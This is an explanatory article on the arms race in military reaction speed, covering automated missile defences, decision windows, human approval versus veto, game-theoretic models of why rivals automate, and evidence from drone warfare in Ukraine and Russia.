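# The arms race in military reaction speed among states and armed groups

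## Why armed forces automate their responses

An arms race in military reaction speed is a competition in which each armed force shortens the time it needs to answer a threat because its opponents are shortening theirs. The competitors may be states, or states and armed groups, meaning organised non-state forces such as insurgents, militias and cartels. Reaction time runs from when a threat becomes detectable to when the response takes effect, for example from a missile's first radar echo to the burst that brings it down. Better radars and faster interceptors shorten it, and so does removing people from the sequence. An operator needs seconds to read a screen and a commander may need minutes to weigh an order, while a computer applies a stored rule almost at once. An automated response is a military reaction that a machine starts without waiting for a person to approve that particular action.

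Since 1980, warships have carried guns that find and fire at incoming missiles by themselves. The prospect of automating much of warfare in this way is newer. In April 2026 the US armed forces revised their doctrine for choosing targets. Bloomberg reporters read the document and found that its drafters expect a move from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and that they cite the speed of future warfare as a reason (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, 2026). The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two positions are just about compatible, since the doctrine concerns the future and the reply concerns present practice.

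### From detection to response

A defender has to sense an object, identify it as a missile, an airliner or a flock of birds, decide how to respond, and act. Military writers usually call this sequence the OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide, act. The term comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot turned strategist, who spoke of "operating inside" an opponent's loop, which means completing the cycle faster so that the opponent is always responding to a situation that has already changed. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was using the term by the mid-1970s, but he still described a simple linear sequence in 1989 and did not need a sketch of the loop until the early 1990s, for a last briefing.

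Automation shortens some steps more than others. Machines have done the sensing since the invention of radar, and an interceptor's flight time depends on its speed. The large savings are in identification, decision, and the handovers between crews or consoles. The radio link to a remotely controlled weapon also adds a delay between the operator's command and the weapon's response. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argue that a weapon that needs no link avoids this delay and so gains a tactical advantage over a remotely controlled opponent.

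Besides speed, Altmann and Sauer list lower personnel costs and protection against an enemy who jams or hijacks the communications link as motives for automating. Of these motives, only speed directly affects how long anyone has to think.

### The decision window

The decision window is the part of the available time left for judgement once sensing, communication and the response itself are subtracted. In symbols:

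W = D / v − s − c − r

D is the distance at which the threat becomes detectable, v its speed, s the time needed to form a track (a reliable estimate of the threat's position and course), c the communication delay, and r the time the response takes to arrive. Suppose a missile becomes detectable 30 km from a ship, and the operator sits at the weapon's own console, so c is zero.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
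|---|---|---|
| From detection to arrival | 100 s | 33 s |
| Forming a track | −10 s | −10 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −15 s | −15 s |
| Left for judgement | 75 s | 8 s |

These figures are illustrative and don't describe a particular weapon, but the distance of 30 km is realistic enough. A ship's radar first detects a missile flying a few metres above the waves at roughly that range, because the curve of the Earth hides it until then.

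Tripling the missile's speed cuts its flight time to a third but the decision window to about a ninth, from 75 seconds to about 8, because tracking and interception still take 25 seconds. At 1,200 m/s, no time is left to decide. An operator with 75 seconds can check a second sensor, call the bridge and ask whether a friendly aircraft is due, while an operator with 8 seconds can do little more than press a button. An operator who deliberates for 20 seconds takes 45 seconds in total to respond, which is well within the time available against the slower missile but 12 seconds too late against the faster one.

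Most complications leave the operator less time to decide. If the operator sits far away and the link adds a four-second delay, the windows fall to 71 seconds for the slow missile and 4 for the fast one. If five missiles arrive together and one person must judge them in turn, that person has 15 seconds for each slow missile and less than two for each fast one. Saturation attacks exploit this limit by sending more objects at once than a defence can track, decide on or shoot down. A defender who wants time for a second shot, in case the first misses, must subtract another 15 seconds from the window. Against the 900 m/s missile, even an instant decision then leaves no time for one unless the system also forms its track in about three seconds instead of ten. A force that automates the decision therefore soon has reason to automate the steps around it.

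Armed forces can also gain time by detecting missiles from further away. Detecting the faster missile at 90 km would restore the full 75 seconds, and a radar on an aircraft can detect missiles that the horizon hides from a radar on a mast. Automation is most attractive where earlier warning is impossible or too expensive.

### Approval, veto, or neither

How much a machine may do in the time available to respond depends on its design and on orders. It may find, track and aim at targets but need a person's approval each time it fires. It may instead proceed under a person's supervision unless someone stops it. Or it may operate without human involvement once someone has switched it on. These arrangements are usually described as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, respectively.

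Approval and veto differ in what happens if the operator does nothing in the time available. A weapon that needs approval does not fire, so the missile may hit the ship, while a weapon that fires unless vetoed may shoot at an airliner or a friendly jet. Such errors have happened with automated air defences. A veto also works only if there is time to use it. If a machine fires as soon as it has a track, its supervisor may in practice be able to stop only the later shots.

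The best-known official categories of autonomous weapons come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive on how the US armed forces may develop and use them. It counts weapons as autonomous if they can choose and attack targets by themselves after someone has switched them on. These include "operator-supervised" weapons, which people can override. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones.

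The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons made approval easier for some weapons because they had to respond quickly. Most new autonomous weapons needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. The department waived that review for operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vessels, vehicles or staffed bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they target equipment rather than people. The directive did not cover autonomous cyber capabilities. All weapons under it had to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that US diplomats described in 2016 as deliberately vague. As Just Security notes, the appropriate level depends partly on the time available to engage, so a shorter window can lower the standard. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and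 update the directive within 90 days.

### Where the categories blur

Altmann and Sauer distinguish automatic from autonomous weapons by the setting they operate in. Automatic weapons repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits, in fairly controlled surroundings. Autonomous weapons, as they use the term, operate for longer in open and changing surroundings, against varied targets that may include vehicles with people inside, and may adapt their behaviour. A sailor who switches on a defensive gun knows roughly what it will fire at and where, but according to a November 2026 explainer from the news outlet Anews, the user of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when. Artificial intelligence does not separate the two kinds, since some autonomous weapons work without it. Many drones are not autonomous, because they are under full remote control.

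The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon includes a ship's gun that selects and engages missiles after activation, but Altmann and Sauer treat such a gun as an automatic precursor to one. They admit there is a considerable grey area, and give the example of a defence that automatically targets the source of incoming fire. Such a system still protects its owners, but it fires at a place where there are probably people.

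An outside observer, including an enemy, can examine a drone and still not know whether a person or software was choosing its targets. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission themselves, as having an operator "on the loop", supervising and able to intervene. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final call on each target. Just Security takes this as evidence that users were running a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. STM, the manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, maintains that a human operator conducts the drone's strikes. But a 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there, which STM disputes.

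Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets or actions and leave the formal decision to a person. They don't fire weapons, but they shorten the same middle steps of the sequence. When the Pentagon announced new tools of this kind in June 2026, its chief AI officer promised to keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision", NDTV reported. Klare (2023) is more wary in *Assessing the Dangers*, a report for the Arms Control Association, arguing that automated battle-management systems could help commanders cope with a deluge of information but could also usurp their role in combat decisions. Much depends on how much time the person has. An officer with ten minutes to consider a recommendation can reject it for good reasons, but if the officer has only eight seconds, requiring approval is hard to distinguish from letting the system act by default with a veto that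 nobody uses.

### Why missile defence came first

The standard example of an automatic defence is the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that is a warship's last layer of protection against missiles and aircraft. According to GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, it combines functions that separate systems usually perform, from search and threat evaluation to tracking, firing and ceasing fire. The US Navy ran operational tests aboard USS Bigelow in 1977. Production began in 1978 and the first installation, on USS Coral Sea, followed in 1980, according to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021). The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about 20 seconds of continuous fire. A missile travelling at 900 m/s covers its last two kilometres in just over two seconds.

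C-RAM (Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar) is a version of the same design that defends ground positions. The online reference page *CIWS Phalanx Tests* records its deployment against incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

Militaries first automated their defences against missile and mortar attacks. Altmann and Sauer explain that militaries made it possible for these systems to fire without human involvement because such attacks can leave too little time for a person to react. These defences were also easy to automate for other reasons. The targets are inanimate, fast and headed straight for what the weapon protects, so a simple rule picks them out fairly well. The weapon stays in one place or on its own ship or trailer. The consequences of holding fire are plain to everyone on board.

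Israel's Harpy drone suggests that easily recognised targets were as important a reason to automate as the need for speed. The Harpy, in service from the early 1990s, searched for enemy radars and destroyed them, and according to Just Security it is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition. Its users were not responding to a missile seconds away, but its targets were easy to identify because radars reveal themselves by transmitting. Decades of experience with automatic defences are therefore good evidence about how automation handles clear signals in uncluttered settings, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle a street or a crowded airspace in a crisis.

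### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategists use two terms from the nuclear debate to assess whether quicker responses make anyone safer. Altmann and Sauer take both from *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), in which the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, examined President Reagan's plans for defence against nuclear missiles.

Crisis stability is the degree to which the opposing forces' characteristics reduce the incentive to start using nuclear weapons in a crisis. The Office of Technology Assessment counted a weapon as destabilising if it added significant incentives to attack, and particularly "to attack quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information". It compared the results of striking first with those of striking second. If both sides can absorb a blow and still retaliate, the difference is small and leaders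 can wait. Its extreme example of instability was a pair of space-based missile defences, each vulnerable only to the other, where whoever fired first might largely disarm the opponent. The idea also applies to conventional forces, where a crisis is stable when neither side feels pressure to strike first or quickly.

Arms-race stability concerns how planned deployments affect the scope and pace of the arms race. A deployment is destabilising in this sense if it is likely to prompt the other side to match it, which then leads the first side to deploy still more.

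A weapon can make a first strike less likely and still encourage an arms race. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that missile defence might discourage an aggressor by making the success of an attack uncertain, but also give both sides a reason to build more weapons to remove that uncertainty. The automatic ship gun could have similar effects. A captain who trusts it has less need to shoot first in a tense encounter, but an opponent who still wants to be able to sink the ship has a reason to buy faster missiles, or more of them.

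## The argument that a rival's automation forces one's own

A captain who trusts an automatic gun and an opponent who buys faster missiles to beat it are in an arms race in the everyday sense. Scholars of war usually use the term more strictly, and mostly measure arms races by spending. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers wrote in an open letter that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, replied in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that no such race was under way, but that competition in speed could still leave every country worse off. Both claims can be true because a military can get faster without spending much.

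### What counts as an arms race

Scharre took his definition from Michael Wallace, who wrote in 1979 that an arms race involves "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth must come from the military rivalry, not domestic causes. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 20 or 25%. Other scholars set different thresholds and some set none, but an unusually rapid build-up is a common criterion. The standard examples are Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union.

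By this definition the United States and China arguably qualify as rivals, but in 2021 spending on military AI fell short. Scharre cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. He also objected to the word "arms", since AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He held the same view in October 2025, when he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI took up roughly 1% of the US defence budget and that countries were competing to adopt the technology best.

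Scharre preferred to speak of a security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes for its own security make other states less secure. Robert Jervis gave the idea its usual definition in 1978. Charles Glaser later pointed out that making a rival less secure isn't obviously bad, since it may deter the rival from attacking. But the rival's response can cancel the original gain, so that both have wasted their money, or it can change warfare for the worse. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and the gas then added to soldiers' suffering on both sides without giving either a significant advantage.

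Scharre accepted the phrase "arms race in speed" in a biological sense. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs used "arms race" in 1979 for the adaptations and counter-adaptations of competing animals, such as predators and their prey. If gazelles evolve to run faster, only the faster cheetahs eat. After many generations both species are faster, but the cheetahs catch about as many gazelles as before. This kind of race requires only that each side's adaptation puts pressure on the other, even if spending doesn't rise.

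Altmann and Sauer also set no spending threshold for an arms race. They say a race can be qualitative, and is especially worrying when a new technology promises a clear military advantage and rivals make special efforts to get it first, or at least not to fall behind. They expect autonomous weapons to set off such a race. Much of the disagreement over whether an "AI arms race" exists is therefore about definitions, although the claim about spending can be checked.

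### The money in 2026

American budgets have changed considerably since Scharre wrote. The table shows recent growth alongside Wallace's thresholds. The 2025 figures come from SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military spending. China's 2026 budget comes from Zhao (2026), *In single-digit growth trend, China proposes 7% rise in defense budget*. The American budget rows are derived from totals in the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) of the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name).

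| | Annual change |
|---|---|
| Wallace: normal growth | 4 to 5% |
| Wallace: arms race | above 10% |
| United States, 2025 | −7.5% |
| China, 2025 | +7.4% |
| Russia, 2025 | +5.9% |
| China, 2026 budget | +7% |
| United States, fiscal 2026 budget | +17% |
| United States, fiscal 2027, full request | +44% |
| United States, fiscal 2027, without the extra $350 billion | +9% |

The budget rows are not adjusted for inflation, but the American increase in fiscal 2026 still exceeds Wallace's threshold. The next year's increase depends on Congress. The administration asked for $1.1 trillion through the ordinary process and another $350 billion in "mandatory" money, which needs a separate bill. In November 2026 Mike Rogers, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said this bill "is not going to happen" and suggested a version with around $100 billion for defence, according to Defense Daily's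 *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. Under his version, spending would rise by 19%.

Wallace's test is still not met, because it requires at least two countries, and Chinese and Russian spending is growing somewhat faster than normal but well short of 10%. The American increase also has causes that have little to do with reaction time. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigns $113 billion to the defence industry, largely for minerals, factories and loans, and $36 billion mostly to barracks and other facilities. CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass* reported that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, wanted the Pentagon to persuade colleagues that the forces were "running out of everything". The Congressional Research Service quotes the Pentagon's acting comptroller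 describing the items in the mandatory request as "kind of a one-time plus up", and a one-year surge fits poorly with the idea of a spiral.

The American request for automation funding has grown much faster than the total request. The Department of War asked for $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that link commanders to their forces, and $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Together these sums make up almost 8% of the full request, if they don't overlap. DefenseScoop (2026) highlighted a request of up to $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before.

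Most of this depends on the same doubtful bill. Without the mandatory money for AI infrastructure and drones, at most about $27 billion remains, or 2.5% of $1.1 trillion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its spending bill, lists only $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. None of these shares is strictly comparable with the 0.7% of 2020, which covered only AI research and development. The newer totals include data centres and drones that people fly by remote control. The Standard's *China boosts defence spending 7pc in drive to modernise by 2035* reports that China gives no breakdown of its defence spending, so nobody outside the country can make the same calculation for it.

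So Scharre's verdict still holds, though less comfortably than in 2021. But total spending is a poor measure of speed. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that if the extra money did not arrive, the department would have to ask how many traditional high-end weapons it was willing to "sacrifice" for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Automation would then advance while total spending stayed flat. Even within the $53.6 billion drone programme, only $4.5 billion is for the software, control systems and interfaces that let autonomous machines work together. Changing a weapon so that it no longer waits for approval may take little more than new code.

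### The argument in premises

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, voiced the best-known version of this worry in May 2016. He asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" while American machines were still only helping people, and the Terminators turned out to make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". The full argument has four premises.

1. The side that responds faster tends to win the engagement.
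2. Waiting for a person's approval costs enough time to affect who wins.
3. Each side sees that the other is automating, or suspects it.
4. Nothing enforces mutual restraint.

If all of these hold, both sides automate and give up some control over their own forces, but their gains in speed cancel out.

This race might end in what some Chinese scholars have called a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat outpaces human decisions. Scharre cites Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, among others. In the United States, John Allen and Amir Husain used the term "hyperwar" in 2017 for much the same scenario. Machines already fight at their own pace in last-ditch defence against missiles, and in a hyperwar they would do so across large parts of a front. Scharre compares the people in charge to a coach on the sidelines, who can change the general instructions but can't intervene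 in the play. Political leaders might struggle to limit or end a war that their own forces were fighting faster than they could make decisions. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that reaching that point might take several decades.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, discusses the same trade-off in "When Speed Kills" (2019). According to GovAI's summary of a talk on the subject, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he examines autonomous weapons through their potential to speed up operations and their potential to reduce human control over battlefield choices. A state that automates gains speed but gives up control, so whether a rival can force it to automate depends on how much control it would lose.

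### A two-player game

Two evenly matched rivals each choose whether to keep human approval or to automate. The table gives one side's payoff in points, and the same table applies to the other side.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 5 | 0 |
| Automate | 6 | 1 |

Automating earns a side 6 points instead of 5 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival automates. It is the better choice in both cases, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. Both sides therefore automate and get 1 point each, although both would have preferred the 5 they would have got by holding back together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and anyone who says that a rival's automation makes one's own inevitable is assuming something like it.

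The payoff for automating alone might be 4 instead of 6, with the other payoffs unchanged, if the automated force sometimes shoots down its own aircraft or its commanders put a high value on control. A side then does better to keep human approval if it expects the rival to show restraint, since 5 beats 4, but it still does better to automate if it expects the rival to automate, since 1 beats 0. Mutual restraint is now stable, because neither side gains by abandoning it alone, but so is mutual automation. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

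What a side does in an assurance game depends on what it expects. If p is the probability that the rival automates, the average payoffs are:

Keep approval: 5(1 − p)

Automate: 4(1 − p) + p

The expected payoffs of automating and holding back are equal, at 2.5 points each, when p is 0.5. A side therefore automates only if it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to do so. This threshold falls to one in three if automating alone is worth 4.5 points. If automating alone is worth 4 points but the slower side loses 5 points instead of nothing, as it might where the first exchange decides the war, the threshold falls to one in seven.

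The numbers are invented, but the difference between the games affects which policies can work. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance achieves nothing, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still automate for the 6 points. Only enforcement or a change in the payoffs can help. In an assurance game, believable evidence of restraint may be all that either side needs, and talk of a race can start one by raising each side's estimate of p. Scharre advises governments to avoid claiming that an AI arms race is under way, partly because such claims encourage rivals to take shortcuts, and this advice is much more useful in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma.

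Work's remarks fit the assurance game better, because he prefers restraint if the other side shows it but doubts that it will. Altmann and Sauer quote him from March 2016 saying that the United States "will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision", except against things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber or electronic attacks. He then conceded that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would have to decide how best to compete. Altmann and Sauer take him to mean that delegating lethal authority is inevitable, which is a stronger claim than he makes in the words they quote.

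Washington's tone has changed in ten years. In early 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, called for rapid integration of AI and autonomy into the forces, borrowing Elon Musk's instruction to "accelerate like hell", according to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*. A government that wants speed regardless of what its rivals do acts as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. However, a speech about adopting technology quickly doesn't establish which weapons may fire without approval.

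One government that would automate whatever its rival did may be enough to lead both to automate. Suppose China would gain 6 points by automating alone and the United States only 4. China then automates regardless of what it expects the United States to do, and the United States, knowing this, does best to follow. The result is the same with the countries reversed. The payoffs surely differ between missions too. A navy gains from automatic missile defence whether or not its enemies automate, while an army choosing targets in a city could easily lose by removing human approval.

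Governments can also misjudge their payoffs. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a life cycle in which people first overestimate a technology's effectiveness, in a "hype period", and may later trust it less than it deserves, in a "trust gap". He is writing about nuclear forces, but the idea also applies here. During a hype period, a government may believe that automating alone is worth 6 when it is worth 4, and so give up restraint that would have served it better.

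### Speed against quality

In posing his question, Work already concedes that the faster decisions might be bad. Scharre thinks that, given the limits of current AI, people and machines make the best decisions together, and that the machines' clearest contribution is speed. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed may let a country win a conflict sooner but can also make it lose sooner. Altmann and Sauer expect speed to prevail, but they acknowledge that autonomous weapons could attack their own side faster than anyone could intervene, and that this danger gives militaries a reason to keep people involved.

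The game changes again if haste does enough damage. Suppose the automated side wastes its missiles on decoys, so that a careful opponent who keeps approval gets 2 points instead of 0. Automating in response would bring only 1. With a payoff of 4 for automating alone, keeping approval is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so a rival's automation is no reason to automate.

Whether haste does that much harm depends on the task. It seldom does in missile defence, where the targets are easy to recognise. Altmann and Sauer expect speed to be an advantage in air combat too, where an autonomous aircraft could react sooner and make turns that no pilot would survive. They conclude that "operational speed will reign supreme" in every domain. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, since they say development is furthest along in the air and under water, where there is less clutter. The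 premise that faster forces win is well supported for fast engagements with clear targets, but mostly conjecture for the rest.

### Where the time goes

Human approval may also account for only a small part of the time a strike takes. If a strike on a mobile missile launcher needs 20 minutes to confirm the target, 2 minutes to get approval and 18 minutes for the weapon to fly there, removing the approval cuts the total from 40 minutes to 38, a saving of 5%. A commander would gain more by moving the weapon closer. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest and most dangerously in cyber conflict, partly because logistics don't hold back cyber operations as they do physical warfare.

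The usual reply is that the other steps will get faster, which will increase the pressure to automate approval. If software confirms the launcher's position in one minute and a faster missile arrives in five, the same two minutes of approval make up a quarter of the total. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018), an article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, makes this point, describing shrinking reaction times as threatening to turn people both in and on the loop "into liabilities".

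The number of weapons may matter more than their reaction speed. Scharre observes that armies have squads, platoons and companies because no commander could give separate orders to 10,000 soldiers. He thinks the large change will come with swarms of drones that coordinate with one another and adapt to the enemy together. An operator who approved one target every ten seconds would need almost 28 hours to approve 10,000. The operator could instead approve the attack as a whole, and many militaries would presumably do that. A person would still formally authorize the attack, but the machines would make most of the choices that a person used to approve.

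### Seeing the other side's automation

States can use satellites to count ships, aircraft and tanks, but not to inspect the software that governs when a drone may fire. Altmann and Sauer stress that much of the underlying technology is civilian and cheap, and that even a remotely controlled combat drone could be converted to fire autonomously. Scharre writes that a country can tell that its enemy has three times as many aircraft, but may have no way short of fighting to find out whose swarming algorithm is better.

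This weakens the claim that each side sees the other automate, though it hardly weakens the argument, because suspicion does the same work. Altmann and Sauer describe races in which speculation about the rival's progress adds to the effect of observing it. In an assurance game a state that has kept approval can't easily prove it, and an anxious rival may put p above the threshold with nothing to go on. (Ways of proving it belong with "Agreements and designs that could slow the exchange".)

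A state that has automated may have trouble proving it. The Lowy Institute describes a thought experiment by Horowitz, who imagines the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with autonomous weapons on the American ships blockading the island. The ships would fire automatically on any Soviet vessel that broke through. If Moscow believed this, the Soviet captains would bear the responsibility for starting a war, and they might turn back. But Moscow could also think the Americans were bluffing. An automated threat deters only those who believe it is automated, so a government that wants to deter others has reason to publicize its automation, which alarms everyone else.

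In practice, governments reveal a fair amount about their plans. A request to raise one office's budget more than 200-fold is public, and so are plans for a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in late September 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026). A planner in Beijing can conclude from both that the United States wants far more autonomous systems, but still has to guess how much human approval those systems will need, which is the fact that matters most for the game.

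### What could hold states back

Stock traders have also raced for speed, using programs that act within milliseconds and have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. Scharre contrasts this with war, where no regulator stands above the states and nobody can impose a pause.

Rivals can sometimes enforce restraint themselves if they face the same choice year after year. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose each side will respond to the other's automation by automating permanently. A side that cheats scores 6 points a year instead of 5 until its rival notices, then loses four points a year compared with mutual restraint. If the rival notices after one year, the cheat is three points behind by the end of the second. If the rival takes ten years, the cheat is ten points ahead before its first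 loss. Hidden software makes long delays more likely, and the threat of later punishment does little to deter a side that expects to win the war first.

A different objection is that militaries don't need enforcement because they want human control for their own reasons. Scharre told Rodriguez that senior American officers strongly believe people should stay in the loop, even though official policy doesn't require it. Such preferences are the best reason to think that automating alone is worth less than its gain in speed suggests. In the game, they move a state from the prisoner's dilemma towards the assurance game, but the state would still have reason to automate if it became convinced that its rival had. Scharre also recalls that the cavalry wasn't particularly enthusiastic about tanks, which suggests that such preferences may not last.

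In "War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus" (2023), Jon Lindsay objects that the debate about military automation overlooks the institutions that automation depends on. A machine can take over a decision only where an organisation has good data and has settled on its goals. Navies have met these conditions for the last seconds of missile defence, but they are much harder to meet in a confused battle, where aims shift and the enemy tries to corrupt the data. Horowitz cites Lindsay and Joshua Rovner on the gap between what people expect of a technology and what they can implement, and adds that militaries are often conservative about new capabilities. If Lindsay is right, automation should spread unevenly and stall where judgement is hardest, however fast a rival claims to be.

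The planned Autonomous Warfare Command and a project to reform how the Pentagon buys autonomous systems may remove bureaucratic obstacles. But they can't supply clean data from a battlefield or settle what a commander should want there, so they address only part of Lindsay's argument.

The more troubling reply is that a slow institution can still be reckless. Scharre's example is the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years to go from conception to first operational deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight. The V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, crashed four times during development, killing 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect that later caused the crash in which 19 of the 30 died. Lindsay's conditions determine whether automation works well, but a government that fears a rival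 is ahead can still field it badly.

Scharre expects whatever works on the battlefield to prevail in the end, and thinks militaries are cautious partly because they never really know what will work until they fight. The payoffs in the game are also guesses about what will work, and a single war can lead every government watching it to revise them.

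## What recent wars and cyber defence show

The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, and the daily contest between hackers and network defenders, offer some evidence of why armed forces automate. If the speed of rivals is the main reason, automation should appear where the outcome depends on seconds, and should spread after an opponent gets faster. But forces may also automate for the other reasons Altmann and Sauer list, such as jamming and personnel costs, or because they have more targets than people can examine. An army that loses most of its drones to jamming would want drones that steer themselves even if its enemy were slow to make decisions.

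### From radio control to onboard guidance

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) uses interviews with soldiers and manufacturers to trace the series of measures and countermeasures involving small drones on the Ukrainian front. In spring 2022 Ukrainian units used commercial quadcopters to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 km away. Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers, which drown a drone's control signal in radio noise. By autumn the Ukrainians had added amplifiers and remote antennas. First-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target through a camera feed, appeared in early 2023. Over that year jammers shrank from multi-tonne trucks to devices of 1 to 30 kg, and operators learned to identify and jam the specific frequency a drone was using.

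Fibre-optic drones followed in 2024. They unspool a thin cable that carries video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Ukraine had experimented with the idea since 2022 but struggled to make many, while Russia scaled up production from November 2024. Ukraine has since caught up somewhat. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026), the defence ministry supplied almost as many in less than four months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

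Fibre-optic drones are hard to explain as a product of a race in reaction speed. The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to fly, and a person controls it all the way to the target. Both armies accepted those drawbacks to keep the link between drone and operator.

Onboard guidance solves the same problem without a cable. The pilot locks the software onto a target, and a small computer then tracks it in the camera image and steers the drone over the last stretch. DroneXL (2026) puts this stretch at roughly 370 to 500 metres. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The pilot has already chosen the target by then, so the software mainly allows the drone to complete the attack if the link fails. DroneXL also cites a New York Times estimate that Russian jamming brings down roughly 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones before they reach their targets.

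Autonomous navigation seems to make drones much more accurate. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. It gives a success rate of 10 to 20% for drones under manual control and 70 to 80% for drones that navigate by themselves, so units could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a 12% hit rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75% rate means 1.3. But they are estimates from people who make or use the drones, and a "success" could mean a strike within a reasonable radius of the target.

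The interviews also showed that the Ukrainian military's central aim was to take its soldiers out of direct combat, since Russia has far more troops. Self-steering drones help because a new operator can learn to use their autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

### What each side has fielded

AI guidance was rare in 2024. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine contracted for that year, only 10,000, about 0.5%, definitely had it (Breaking Defense, 2025). *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones, but gives no percentages.

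The best figure for 2026 covers only one weapon, the American-made Hornet, which can fly more than 200 km. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used over 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. At that rate Ukraine would use 40,000 a year, equal to about 2% of the number of FPV drones it built in 2024, which was more than 2 million. AI guidance has therefore become normal for one important type of weapon, but its share of the whole fleet remains uncertain. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) said in March that Ukraine's military AI still mainly kept a human in the loop.

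Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap foam and plywood drone, carries a basic homing system. Russian forces launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, against roughly 400 of the better-known Lancet. Cost explains much of the difference. A Lancet costs around $50,000, while the first Molniyas cost about $300 and even the best-equipped about $5,000. The Molniya's software follows whatever moving, high-contrast object the operator has locked onto, without recognising what it is, and continues the attack if the signal drops. A larger share of drones therefore carries this guidance than needs it on a given day.

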